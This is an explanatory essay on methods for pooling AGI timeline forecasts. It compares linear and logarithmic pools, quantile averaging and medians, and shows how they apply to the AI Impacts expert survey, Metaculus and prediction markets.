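The linear pool gives the largest guaranteed improvement in Brier score over picking a source at random. Neyman and Roughgarden proved that the logarithmic pool does the same for the log score. They also proved that other proper scoring rules have corresponding pools, subject to a technical condition that the common rules meet.

If two equally weighted sources put the chance of AGI by some date at 10% and 50%, the linear pool is 30%. The odds are 1/9 and 1, with a geometric mean of 1/3, so the logarithmic pool is 25%. The table shows the penalties, with the log score's sign reversed so that lower is better throughout.

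| Forecast | Log penalty if AGI arrives | Log penalty if not | Brier penalty if AGI arrives | Brier penalty if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random source (on average) | 1.498 | 0.399 | 0.530 | 0.130 |
| Logarithmic pool, 25% | 1.386 | 0.288 | 0.563 | 0.063 |
| Linear pool, 30% | 1.204 | 0.357 | 0.490 | 0.090 |

On the log score, the logarithmic pool scores 0.112 better than a source picked at random, whether or not AGI arrives. The linear pool scores 0.294 better if AGI arrives but only 0.043 better if it doesn't, so its guaranteed improvement is smaller. On the Brier score, the linear pool scores 0.040 better than a randomly picked source in either case, while the logarithmic pool scores worse than one if AGI arrives.

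Neyman and Roughgarden regard the choice of scoring rule as a value judgement. Under the log score, 1% and 0.1% are very different forecasts, while under the Brier score they are nearly the same. Someone who cares about that difference has a reason to use the logarithmic pool as well as the log score. The theorem is about how a pool scores in the worst case, compared with picking a source at random, so it doesn't predict which pool will be more accurate. On real questions, one pool can beat the other on both scores.

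### Should it be the default?

Supporters of the logarithmic pool recommend it as the default for combining people's considered opinions, but they average the probabilities when combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions. They cite the logarithmic pool's external Bayesianity, its record on resolved questions and its sensitivity to confident forecasts. If one source gives 10% and a better-informed one gives 1 in 1,000, the logarithmic pool is 1.0%. If the better-informed source gives 1 in 10,000 instead, the pool drops to 0.3%. The linear pool is about 5% in both cases.

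*Average probabilities, not log odds* replies that an extreme probability needn't come from strong evidence. A forecast is more informative the further it is from the baseline, which isn't always 50%. For example, two experts might forecast the next 20 tosses of a coin. The first has no special knowledge and gives every possible sequence the same chance, about one in a million. The second claims to know something remarkable and gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The logarithmic pool gives that sequence only about 0.03%, while the linear pool gives it 5%.

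A comment on the post describes a simulation in which extreme forecasts do signal better information. Calibrated forecasters all watch the same stream of evidence, but each stops at a random time, and nobody knows who watched longest. Those who watched longer tend to give probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, and averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. AGI forecasts are somewhat similar, since a respondent to a 2023 survey stopped watching three years before a platform's forecasters did in 2026. But the dates of AGI forecasts are public, so it seems better to give newer forecasts more weight directly than to rely on their being more extreme.

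The most awkward cases for the logarithmic pool involve decisions. Suppose a safe option is worth 10, and a gamble pays 500 with a probability that two equally trusted sources put at 10% and 0.1%. The linear pool makes the gamble worth about 25, so one should take it, while the logarithmic pool makes it worth about 5, so one should choose the safe option. If the second source's probability were one in a billion instead, the linear pool's result would barely change. But under the logarithmic pool, the gamble would be worth less than the safe option even if the prize were 500,000, despite the first source's 10%. If the second source's probability were zero, the logarithmic pool would make the gamble worth nothing, however large the prize.

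Defenders answer that two competent, calibrated forecasters would almost never disagree by that much. Either the second has seen decisive evidence, and the pool is right to follow that forecast, or there is a serious error that should be found before pooling. This answer works well for experienced forecasters with track records. It is weaker for specialists, who sometimes report figures like one in a billion because a model produced them, without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. A near-zero forecast about AGI seems more likely to reflect this mistake than decisive evidence, because nobody has such evidence about the more distant dates.

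In another example, two sources put the yearly chance that an institution will fail at 10% and 0.1%, so they expect it to last 10 years and 1,000 years. If one of them is right and nobody knows which, the expected life is the average of the two, or 505 years. Averaging the yearly chances instead gives 5.05%, and an expected life of only 20 years. The logarithmic pool of the yearly chances is 1.04%, which gives 96 years. This looks more reasonable than 20 years but is still far too short.

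Both short answers come from treating the pooled yearly chance as fixed, even though each year the institution survives makes the lower estimate of that chance more credible. A linear pool of the two whole distributions accounts for this and gives an expected life of 505 years. A logarithmic pool of the whole distributions does not account for it, and gives a constant yearly chance of 5.2% and an expected life of 19 years. Logarithmic pooling looked better earlier only because it was applied to the yearly chances instead of the distributions. Pooling yearly chances of AGI and projecting them forward causes the same problem.

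No rule that uses only the sources' probabilities can always be right. Suppose three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each privately reports a 50% chance that the third player will win. Either of them would have reported 0% if they had held the king, so the third player must have it, and the correct combined probability is 100%. Both the linear and the logarithmic pool give 50%.

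The choice between averaging probabilities and using a logarithmic pool therefore depends on why the AGI forecasts differ. Averaging is suitable when they rest on rival theories. The logarithmic pool suits forecasters who have each weighed all the theories and whose confidence there is some reason to trust. An aggregator can also use both methods, first applying a logarithmic pool to forecasters who share a theory and then averaging across the theories, weighted by how likely each theory is to be right.

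## Should one pool median dates or whole distributions?

Many summaries of AGI forecasts combine dates instead of probabilities. They list each source's median date and report the middle one or the average. Sometimes this is the only option, because a source has published only a median date. When the sources publish whole distributions, there are at least four ways to combine the forecasts, and people loosely call the result of any of them the "average" or "median" forecast.

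- The *median of medians* is the middle one of the sources' median dates.
- The *median curve* takes the middle one of the sources' cumulative probabilities at each date.
- *Quantile averaging* takes the average of the sources' dates at each probability level. It averages their 25% dates, their 50% dates, and so on.
- The linear pool takes the average of the sources' probabilities at each date.

In the invented example, if the probability in each period is spread evenly over its years, the insider's median date falls in 2030, the platform's in 2036 and the survey's in 2054. The four procedures then give these results:

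| Procedure | Chance by 2030 | 25% date | 50% date | 75% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of medians | below 50% | none | 2036 | none |
| Median curve | 30% | 2030 | 2036 | 2050 |
| Quantile averaging | 17% | 2032 | 2040 | unknown |
| Linear pool | 33% | 2030 | 2037 | 2054 |

The median of medians is little use to the buyer, who wants to know whether the chance of AGI by 2030 is above 10%. From a median date of 2036, she can infer only that the chance is below 50%. Quantile averaging gives her a probability, but it is about half the linear pool's, because the survey's late dates pull the average later. The method also gives no 75% date, since the survey's curve may never reach 75%.

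### Averaging down or across

Each source's forecast can be plotted as an S-shaped cumulative curve, with dates on the horizontal axis and the probability of AGI by each date, from 0% to 100%, on the vertical axis. In the previous section's example, the bell curve centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of 3 years becomes a steep S on the left, and the one centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 12 years becomes a gentler S on the right.

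A vertical line at 2040 crosses the steep curve at almost 100% and the gentle one at 20%. The point halfway between them, 60%, is the linear pool's chance of AGI by 2040. A horizontal line at 50% crosses the curves at 2030 and 2050, and the point halfway between them, 2040, is the median date under quantile averaging. Repeating the first step at every date, or the second at every probability, traces out a complete pooled curve. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, therefore call the linear pool vertical averaging and quantile averaging horizontal averaging.

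Averaging two bell curves horizontally gives another bell curve. Its centre is 2040 and its standard deviation is 7.5 years, the average of 3 and 12. It is wider than the logarithmic pool (4.1 years) but narrower than the linear pool (13.3 years). It gives a 25% chance of AGI after 2045.

### Why averaging dates gives a narrower forecast

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) showed that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles produce distributions with the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance.

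A way to see why is to imagine drawing random dates from each pool. To draw from the linear pool, pick a source at random and then draw a date from its distribution. The dates vary because each source is uncertain, and also because the sources disagree. To draw from the quantile average, pick one percentile at random, say the 90th, read off every source's date at that percentile, and average those dates. Every source contributes to every draw, so the disagreement between them affects where the dates are centred but adds nothing to their spread. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, turns this into a proof that

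variance of the quantile average ≤ average of the sources' variances ≤ variance of the linear pool

For the two bell curves, these figures are 56.25, 76.5 and 176.5.

Cooke points out that the width of the quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the sources are. If the later bell curve moves from 2050 to 2080, the linear pool's standard deviation grows from 13.3 to 26.5 years, but the quantile average's standard deviation stays at 7.5 years while its centre moves to 2055. The quantile average then gives AGI by 2030 a 0.04% chance, although one of the two sources gives it 50%.

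Quantile averaging has a serious drawback if the sources hold rival theories, because it puts most of the probability on dates that neither theory favours. It makes more sense if the sources agree about how uncertain the date is, but random error has shifted each whole forecast earlier or later. Averaging the dates then cancels part of the error without widening the distribution. Yu, Taylor and Meng note in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* that horizontal (quantile) averaging can help when the individual forecasts are too wide, and vertical (probability) averaging when they are too narrow.

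Cooke accepts quantile averaging for one other purpose, interpolating between forecasts of different quantities. Suppose experts have forecast how widely a pollutant will spread 10 km and 20 km downwind, and someone needs a forecast for 15 km. Averaging the probabilities can make the 15 km forecast more uncertain than the 20 km one, which would be absurd. Averaging the quantiles avoids this. It could also help someone who has forecasts for AI that can do half of all office jobs and for AI that can do nearly all of them, and wants one for a milestone in between.

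The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested both methods on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation, and quantile averaging did better whether the linear pool was overconfident or underconfident. Cooke examined 49 studies in which experts answered a total of 580 questions from their own fields with known answers. In 28 of the studies, the quantile averages matched the true values so poorly that calibrated forecasts would have done as badly less than 5% of the time. The same was true of the equally weighted linear pool in only 2 studies. Taylor and Meng cite some research on electricity prices that favours quantile averaging, some that favours the linear pool, and research on wave heights that finds little difference.

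They propose averaging along a slanted line between vertical and horizontal, using past data to set the angle, but AGI forecasts have no such data. AGI forecasts seem closer to the judgements that Cooke studied than to economic forecasts, whose makers soon learn how well they did. Since AGI forecasts also differ by more than their stated uncertainty suggests, the linear pool looks like the safer of the two.

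### Why the median is the same in both directions

Taking the median vertically or horizontally gives the same result, at least when the number of sources is odd. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, used the median for AI Impacts' survey of researchers for this reason, though he had no proof of the property and said only that it was probably a theorem. Hora and colleagues (2013), in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, had already shown that the two medians agree under certain conditions, and Taylor and Meng prove it for any odd number of sources.

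With three sources, the median of their 50% dates is 2040 or earlier exactly when at least two of them give AGI by 2040 a chance of 50% or more. The median of their probabilities for 2040 is 50% or more under the same condition.

For the general case, let there be 2*m* + 1 sources. Write *F*ᵢ(*t*) for source *i*'s probability that AGI arrives by date *t*, and *q*ᵢ(*p*) for the earliest date at which that source's curve reaches *p*. Because the curve never falls, *q*ᵢ(*p*) ≤ *t* exactly when *F*ᵢ(*t*) ≥ *p*. The following statements are then equivalent:

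1. The median of the dates *q*ᵢ(*p*) is *t* or earlier.
2. At least *m* + 1 sources have *q*ᵢ(*p*) ≤ *t*.
3. At least *m* + 1 sources have *F*ᵢ(*t*) ≥ *p*.
4. The median of the probabilities *F*ᵢ(*t*) is *p* or more.

This holds for every date and every probability level, so taking the median date at each level gives the same curve as taking the median probability at each date. The proof also works when a source's curve never reaches *p*, as long as its date is counted as infinitely late.

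The median of medians is therefore the 50% point of the median curve, which is why both gave 2036 in the invented example. If the same people answered all three questions, a survey's published medians for the 25%, 50% and 75% dates are three points on its respondents' median curve.

With an even number of sources, the usual median is the average of the two middle values, so it matters again whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the dates. For two sources, the median of the probabilities is the linear pool, and the median of the dates is the quantile average. For the two bell curves centred on 2030 and 2050, the linear pool gives a 50% date of 2034 and the quantile average gives 2040. In a large survey the two middle answers are usually close together, so the difference is small. It disappears if one always takes the earlier of the two middle dates or, equivalently, the higher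 of the two middle probabilities.

One has to take the medians of cumulative probabilities, because the medians for separate periods may not total 100%. In the invented example, the median probabilities for the four separate periods are 30%, 30%, 22% and 13%, which total 95%. The curve of median cumulative probabilities gives 30%, 35%, 22% and 13%, which total 100%.

Hora and colleagues found that if experts are independent and calibrated, the median curve is better calibrated than the linear pool. But the median can hide a minority view. Suppose three sources give AGI by 2030 a chance of 8% and two others give it 60%. The median is 8% and the linear pool is 28.8%, a difference that could decide whether someone buys a precaution. The median would still be 8% if the two high forecasts rose to 99%. This protects the combined forecast against careless or dishonest answers, but it also discards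 a warning from two of the five sources.

### Very late dates and "never"

An average of dates has no such protection. AGI can't arrive earlier than today, but a respondent can name a date as late as they like. Adamczewski gives the raw answers of researchers who were asked in 2023 how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of each milestone:

| Milestone | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
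| Machines can do every task | 20 years | 1,310 years |
| Machines can do every occupation | 70 years | 784,000 years |

Very few people can produce such a gap. If 99 respondents say 20 years and one says 100,000, the mean is about 1,020 years. Adamczewski rejected averaging years because such outliers would push any given probability of AGI on the pooled curve absurdly far into the future. The geometric mean is less sensitive to them and gives about 22 years for the same 100 answers. But a single answer of "never" makes both means infinite.

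Leaving out everyone who says "never" produces a forecast that describes only the people who expect AGI. It is better to average the sources' probabilities that AGI ever arrives, and separately average their dates on the assumption that it does. However, a source that gives AGI a 10% chance of ever arriving then has as much influence on the dates as one that gives it 95%. The linear pool needs no such adjustment, because it treats "never" as another outcome with a probability.

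For the same reason, the mean is a poor way to summarise a pooled distribution. The blog post *Metaculus and medians* criticises Metaculus for reporting medians on questions where readers need means. In 2022 the site's headline forecast for monkeypox infections was a median of about 248,000, but the mean of the same distribution was about 1.7 million. A health planner should care about the mean, since ten times as many infections do roughly ten times as much harm. But the post's author agreed with a commenter that an expected value would be silly for the arrival of AGI. Moving a source's latest dates from the year 3000 to the year 30000 could shift the mean by centuries, but it would make no difference to any plan.

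### The expert panel's 2050

Sources that report a median date don't always say what it is conditional on. In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 panel survey, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. The panel's dates of 2039, 2050 and 2065 are all conditional on AGI arriving by then. The heading above these results mentions 2050 without the condition, so readers can easily mistake it for the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

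Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% removes the condition:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| end of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 50/80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so the panel's unconditional median is roughly halfway between 2050 and 2065, near 2057. Its unconditional 75% date is between 2065 and 2100, and the published figures don't narrow the range further. The superforecasters on the panel also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, which means a 40% chance by that year.

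The conversion is approximate for another reason. The 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers, and the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the products, as three invented experts show:

| Expert | Before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
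| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, twice the true median of 20%. If B and C swapped their answers about 2050, the overall figures would be 85.5%, 40% and 8%, and multiplying the medians would give the correct result. The method works whenever the experts who are most confident that AGI will come this century are also the ones who expect it soonest. That seems plausible for this panel, but the published medians aren't enough to confirm it. Anyone with the individual answers could avoid the problem by building each expert's unconditional curve before pooling.

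### The spread of medians and the uncertainty of one person

Some surveys publish a chart of their respondents' median dates. The chart shows how much the respondents disagree but not how uncertain each of them is, so it isn't a probability distribution for AGI.

That uncertainty can be very large. In January 2026, two members of the AI Futures Project gave 10% and 90% dates for superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo's dates were 2027 and 2195, and Eli Lifland's were 2028 and 2165. Their 10% dates were a year apart and their 90% dates 30 years apart, but each person's own range covered well over a century. (The group's forecasts have since moved much earlier, as Lifland and colleagues explained in November, so these ranges are out of date as forecasts.)

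A month later, 59 leaders and thinkers concerned with existential risk gave forecasts of AGI. The middle half of their median dates fell between 2032 and 2037. The milestones differ, and a range that covers the middle half of people is naturally narrower than one that covers 80% of a distribution. But the 2032 to 2037 range also measures how much the respondents' medians differ, not the probability that AGI will arrive in those years. If all 59 had given 2035 as their median, the range would have had zero width, even if each of them thought it 10% likely that AGI would take more than a century.

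Someone who has only medians must assume how uncertain each respondent is. One option is to give each respondent a distribution as wide as those published by comparable forecasters, centre it on the respondent's median date, and average the probabilities across respondents.

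## How far did the pooling rule move the results of a large survey of AI researchers?

In October 2023, AI researchers told the research group AI Impacts when they expected machines to be able to do all human work. The published probability curve for one version of the question reached 20% in 2031. Tom Adamczewski pooled the same survey's answers differently in 2024, and his curve reached 20% in 2048, though it reached 80% slightly sooner than the published one. The pooling rule explains only part of the shift, because Adamczewski also merged two questions that the original analysis kept separate.

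### Two questions, each with two wordings

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. They asked 1,714 respondents about machines doing every task, and 774 about machines doing every occupation. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so an occupation counted as soon as someone could build a machine to do it, even if nobody had. Sarma and colleagues, however, describe the occupations question as requiring economic deployment.

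Each respondent gave three numbers. Half named the number of years until the milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 instead of 40 for occupations). Adamczewski lists the median answers:

| Question | Years until 10%, 50% and 90% | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 or 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 5, 20 and 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
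| Occupations | 40, 70 and 100 | 0% | 2% | 10% |

On the tasks question, people asked to name years typically put the 50% point 20 years away. People asked for probabilities typically gave only a 30% chance within 20 years, and did not reach 50% until 40 years. After pooling, Grace and colleagues found 50% dates 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. They had assigned the wordings at random, so the wording, not a difference between the groups, doubled the time to 50%. The same effect appeared in their 2016 and 2022 surveys.

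Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even larger difference, of more than sixty years in all three surveys. Nobody knows why, but the order of the questions may have contributed. Before the occupations question, people were asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think of jobs that are hard to automate. The wording also differed, since only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

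A separate calculation fits the answers about tasks better than those about occupations. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it, then projected that pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years for the pooled tasks forecast and 93 for occupations. The projection assumes a constant pace of progress, so it only weakly supports the earlier dates.

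### From three numbers to a curve

Combining the answers requires a complete probability curve for each person, because one group gave dates and the other gave probabilities, and the tasks and occupations questions use different horizons. If every respondent had answered the same three questions, AI Impacts could have just reported the medians.

In the original method, Grace and colleagues first fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each respondent's three points. They then averaged everyone's curves at each date, which is a linear pool with equal weights.

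Adamczewski changed both steps, using curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points and taking the median curve instead of the average. He also combined the answers about tasks and occupations into one sample. Fewer people had answered about occupations, so he drew repeatedly from their answers until the two questions had equal weight.

| Analysis | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
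| Tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Grace and colleagues also give 2047 for tasks, but their published date for occupations is 2116, not 2110. Adamczewski quotes 2116 elsewhere in his report, so 2110 probably comes from rerunning the calculation. The discrepancy is minor because the occupations curve rises by only about half a percentage point a year before 2110, so six years makes a difference of three percentage points at most.

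The year 2843 is less reliable than the other dates. No respondent gave a probability for anything more than 50 years away, and the median respondent who named years expected a 90% chance within a century. A date 820 years after the survey depends on the far ends of the fitted curves and on a minority who expected full automation extremely late.

### Merging the questions and taking the median

Adamczewski charts the effect of each change and describes its size in words, but he doesn't give a date for each step. His table still has enough data to estimate the effect of merging alone. In a linear pool of two equally weighted groups, the result at any date is halfway between the groups' averages.

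In 2048, the original tasks curve is at about 50%. The occupations curve is at about 18%, estimated from its 10% date of 2037 in the survey paper and its 20% date of 2051. Their average is about 34%, while Adamczewski's median curve is at 20%. In 2103, the tasks curve is still below 80% and the occupations curve is still below 50%, so their average is below 65%. The median curve is at 80% that year.

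Joining the known points with straight lines gives rough dates for the missing step:

| Probability | Tasks only, averaged | Both questions, averaged (estimate) | Both questions, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | about 2037 | 2048 |
| 50% | 2047 | about 2080 | 2073 |
| 80% | 2110 | well after 2110 | 2103 |

Curves like these flatten as they rise, so 2080 is probably a few years too late. If so, merging the questions accounts for nearly all of the shift in the 50% date. When Adamczewski kept the questions separate but used the median and his own curves, the 50% dates were very close to the original ones, which supports this.

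The median mattered at the two ends. It accounts for about 11 of the 17 years by which the 20% date moved. The 80% date had a net change of only seven years because merging made it much later and the median moved it back by even more.

The choice of rule could decide whether the buyer takes her precaution, which is worth its cost if the chance by 2030 is above 10%. If she took the 2023 answers at face value, the original tasks curve would give her more than 15%, and averaging both questions would give roughly 11%. The median curve would probably give nearer 5%, since it doesn't reach 20% until 2048.

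Adamczewski also chose to weight the two questions equally. Weighting every respondent equally instead would have given the tasks question 69% of the weight and raised the merged average for 2048 from 34% to about 40%.

Adamczewski defends merging the two questions. Like 80,000 Hours, he sees no good reason for the gap between their answers, and he attributes it to wording. He points out that the original analysis had already merged the people who named years with the people who gave probabilities, even though wording affected those answers too.

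He also worried about what happens when an analysis offers two results. Of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the survey, six gave only the tasks forecast and one gave both forecasts. Readers of those articles would mostly have seen 2047 and not 2116, which is a good reason to publish a merged figure. It is less clear that the merged figure should be pooled with other sources, because if respondents did understand the questions differently, 2073 is not a forecast of any particular event.

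### Why better-fitting curves changed little

The gamma distribution looks like a serious weakness in the original method. It has only two parameters, so it can match any two of a respondent's three points but usually misses the third. In the worst cases, it fits two points exactly and effectively leaves out the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it a 99.98% chance, which multiplies the odds by 777.

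The fault lies partly in how the original analysis chose the best curve. It minimised the squared gap between the respondent's probability *p* and the curve's probability *q*, so a ten-point error counted the same anywhere on the curve. Adamczewski prefers the log loss:

loss = −[*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)]

This is the curve's expected log penalty if the respondent's probability is right. By squared error, replacing 90% with 99.98% is about as bad as replacing 50% with 60%. By log loss, the first change raises the expected penalty above its minimum by about 26 times as much as the second. Fitting gamma curves this way avoids the absurd cases, although the curves still can't match all three points.

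Adamczewski's "flexible" curves do match them, by smooth interpolation. The method is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves so that others can reproduce the results. He also tried several other families of curve.

He rates the flexible curves' effect on the pooled forecast as minimal and admits that he doesn't fully understand why, given that some of the gamma curves' errors lean in one direction. The main reason is probably that most of the original fits were acceptable. For anyone building a distribution from a source's three published points, this is reassuring about dates between those points, but much less so about dates beyond the last one, where the curve has no answer to match.

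### Why the average starts ahead and falls behind

The average gives a higher probability than the median at early dates and a lower one at late dates. Adamczewski found this pattern for tasks, occupations as a whole and all four specific occupations.

In the raw answers, respondents asked for the chance that machines could do every occupation within 20 years gave a median of 2% but an average of 12%. Most thought it almost impossible, while a minority gave much higher figures, including about 15% of respondents who gave at least 30%. Those high answers raise the average but barely affect the median. Opinion was less lopsided about tasks within 20 years, where the median was 30% and the average was 35%.

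At distant dates, a minority pulls the average down instead of up. By 2500, most respondents' curves for occupations are close to 100%, and so is the median, but a sizeable group still gives low probabilities. If a fifth of respondents thought full automation would never be feasible and everyone else were certain it would be, the average could never exceed 80%, while the median would reach 100%.

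Between those periods, the occupations forecasts split into two large groups, with one near 0% and the other near 100% for 2080 and 2100. The median can then rise quickly over a few decades as the balance between the groups changes, even though few respondents give a probability near the middle. This is why Adamczewski's 20% and 80% dates are only 55 years apart, compared with 79 years for the original tasks curve.

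So the narrower range doesn't mean that the researchers were more certain than the original analysis suggested. In Adamczewski's merged sample, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Some of that spread comes from question wording rather than real differences of opinion. Adamczewski accepts that a purist might say the researchers' views are unstable rather than that the researchers disagree.

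A commenter on the forum post *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* says that at least a quarter of the experts appear certain of automation by 2103, and doubts that such people are experts. Some of them may well be overconfident, but none of them answered a question about 2103. Someone who gave 2043 as their 90% date could appear certain about 2103 only because the fitted curve had flattened out near 100% by then.

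The original charts also had a problem with the narrow band around the average curve, which showed only how precisely the survey had estimated that average. Grace and colleagues warned that the band was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because more people had taken part, not because they agreed more. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would have covered almost the whole chart. Adamczewski replaced the narrow band with one showing the middle half of respondents, and he is more confident in this change than in any of his others.

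### Why the odds could not be averaged

Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of the odds, where a single answer of 0% or 100% overrides all the others. At almost every date, many respondents' curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, so the pooled probability would have gone to 0% or 100% too.

Rounding adds a bias, because the computer can store a number as small as 10⁻¹⁸ but rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1. A curve very close to 100% therefore becomes a certainty, while one equally close to 0% does not. Better programming could fix that, but it wouldn't remove the answers of 0% or 100% that many respondents typed in themselves.

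One way round this is to replace every probability beyond some limit with the limit itself, for example counting anything below 1% as 1% and anything above 99% as 99%. Statisticians call this winsorizing. (Trimming would remove the extreme answers altogether.) The drawback is that the limit largely determines the result. Suppose half of a group says 50% and the other half says 0%:

| Lower limit | Geometric mean of the odds, as a probability |
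|---|---|
| 10% | 25% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

The plain average of 50% and 0% is 25%, the same as in the first row. Adamczewski informally compared the two methods on the survey and found that the plain average gave roughly the same curve as averaging the log odds with limits of 10% and 90%. In effect, a respondent who said 0.1% had much the same influence on the plain average as one who said 10%.

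He considers limits that tight extreme, and finds it odd to distrust answers of 10% and 90% when half of the respondents had to name dates for those probabilities. But the comparison doesn't show that the average is wrong. Its limits would be about right if events that researchers give a 0.1% chance happen nearly as often as those they give 10%, and the survey has no resolved forecasts of full automation to check this against.

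### A weak preference for the median

AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which announced the new analysis, calls the changes improvements, but Adamczewski is more cautious. He has high confidence in the flexible curves and moderate confidence in merging the questions, but "very low" confidence that the median is better than the average. He calls the average a reasonable option and chose the median only for convenience, because it gives the same curve from dates as from probabilities.

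That convenience is not evidence that either curve is more accurate. For the buyer's decision, the average seems better because it keeps the forecasts of the minority who expected automation soon.

A newer wave of the survey could at least replace the 2023 answers. Grace mentioned a 2024 wave with results "coming soon" in *FAQ*, an October 2025 post about the survey's methods. That was still the latest post on the AI Impacts blog in May 2026, and no results from the 2024 wave seem to have appeared since. AI Impacts plans to analyse future waves with Adamczewski's code, but the code can produce either an average or a median, so using it doesn't settle which will supply the next headline date.

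## Which pooling rules do forecasting platforms, panels and reviews use?

Most of the AGI dates people quote already combine several forecasts. Someone has chosen a pooling rule and weights, and both affect what the published number means and how well it combines with others.

### Metaculus

Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast and leaves out bots. It numbers the forecasts from oldest (1) to newest (*N*) and gives forecast *n* a weight proportional to *e*^√*n*. As a result, about √*N* people have to forecast or update before the published figure, the "Community Prediction", changes much. 80,000 Hours reports nearly 2,000 responses to the AGI question. If each came from a different person and still counted, the newest 60 would have half the total weight.

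These 60 people may have no new information, because anyone can reaffirm an old forecast to give it the weight of a new one. Forecasts also lapse by default after 10% of the question's lifetime, but that is five years for a question open for 50 years.

On yes/no questions, Metaculus's Community Prediction is a median weighted by recency. In a Metaculus example that ignores the weights, three people say 80%, 60% and 20%, so the prediction is 60%. If the person who said 60% withdraws, the prediction falls to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind.

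The rule for date questions is less clear. The site's FAQ first describes the Community Prediction as a median, but later calls it "a median or a weighted aggregate", depending on the question. Most likely, the site uses the median for yes/no questions and a linear pool, which is a weighted average of the forecasters' curves, for questions about dates or quantities. If so, the 2033 median for AGI is the date at which the averaged curve reaches 50%, which can differ from the median of the forecasters' own median dates.

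According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site mixes a low, uniform distribution into every curve to prevent extreme scores. Every date in the question's range therefore has a probability above zero, so a Metaculus curve can't force a date's probability to zero in a logarithmic pool. But much of the probability on very unlikely dates may come from this added distribution rather than from forecasters.

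Older articles may quote a different figure, the "Metaculus Prediction", for which Metaculus gave more weight to forecasters with better records and then extremized the result. Metaculus retired this method in November 2024, so a graph that joins the two series may show a jump caused only by the change of pooling rule.

### Market prices

In a prediction market, people might trade shares that pay $1 if AGI arrives by 2030 and nothing otherwise. If a share costs 20 cents, people often read that as a 20% chance of AGI by 2030. Under one standard assumption about how people bet, this price is a linear pool of the traders' forecasts, with each trader weighted by their money.

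The assumption is that traders maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which makes them careful not to risk everything. Suppose a trader has *m* dollars and believes the probability is *p*, and the price is *q*. The best strategy leaves the trader with *mp*/*q* dollars if AGI arrives and *m*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. Since the traders bet only against one another, their total wealth can't change. Adding up what they would all have if AGI arrives therefore gives

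(*m*₁*p*₁ + *m*₂*p*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*p*ₙ) / *q* = *m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ

so the price *q* is the average of their probabilities, weighted by money.

Suppose that, in the invented example, a bettor with $2,000 uses the insider's forecast of 60%, one with $1,000 uses the platform's 30%, and one with $7,000 uses the survey's 8%. The price is then 20.6 cents. If 2030 ends without AGI, the first bettor has about $1,008 left, the second $882 and the third $8,111. The first bettor's share of the money has fallen from 20% to 10%, which is how Bayes' rule would change the insider's weight in a linear pool.

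Real prices fit the theory only loosely. Many traders bet much more or much less than they should under the theory, and people who don't trade have no weight in the price. Unless the market pays interest, prices also understate the chance of distant events, because a share ties up money until it pays out. If that money could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a share with a 50% chance of paying $1 in ten years is worth only 34 cents today.

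### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, runs a yearly forecasting survey with the AI Futures Project. According to the AI Futures Project, the aggregate is the median of the forecasters' individual medians, so every forecaster counts equally, whatever their track record. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also reports medians, but for several points on the forecast distribution.

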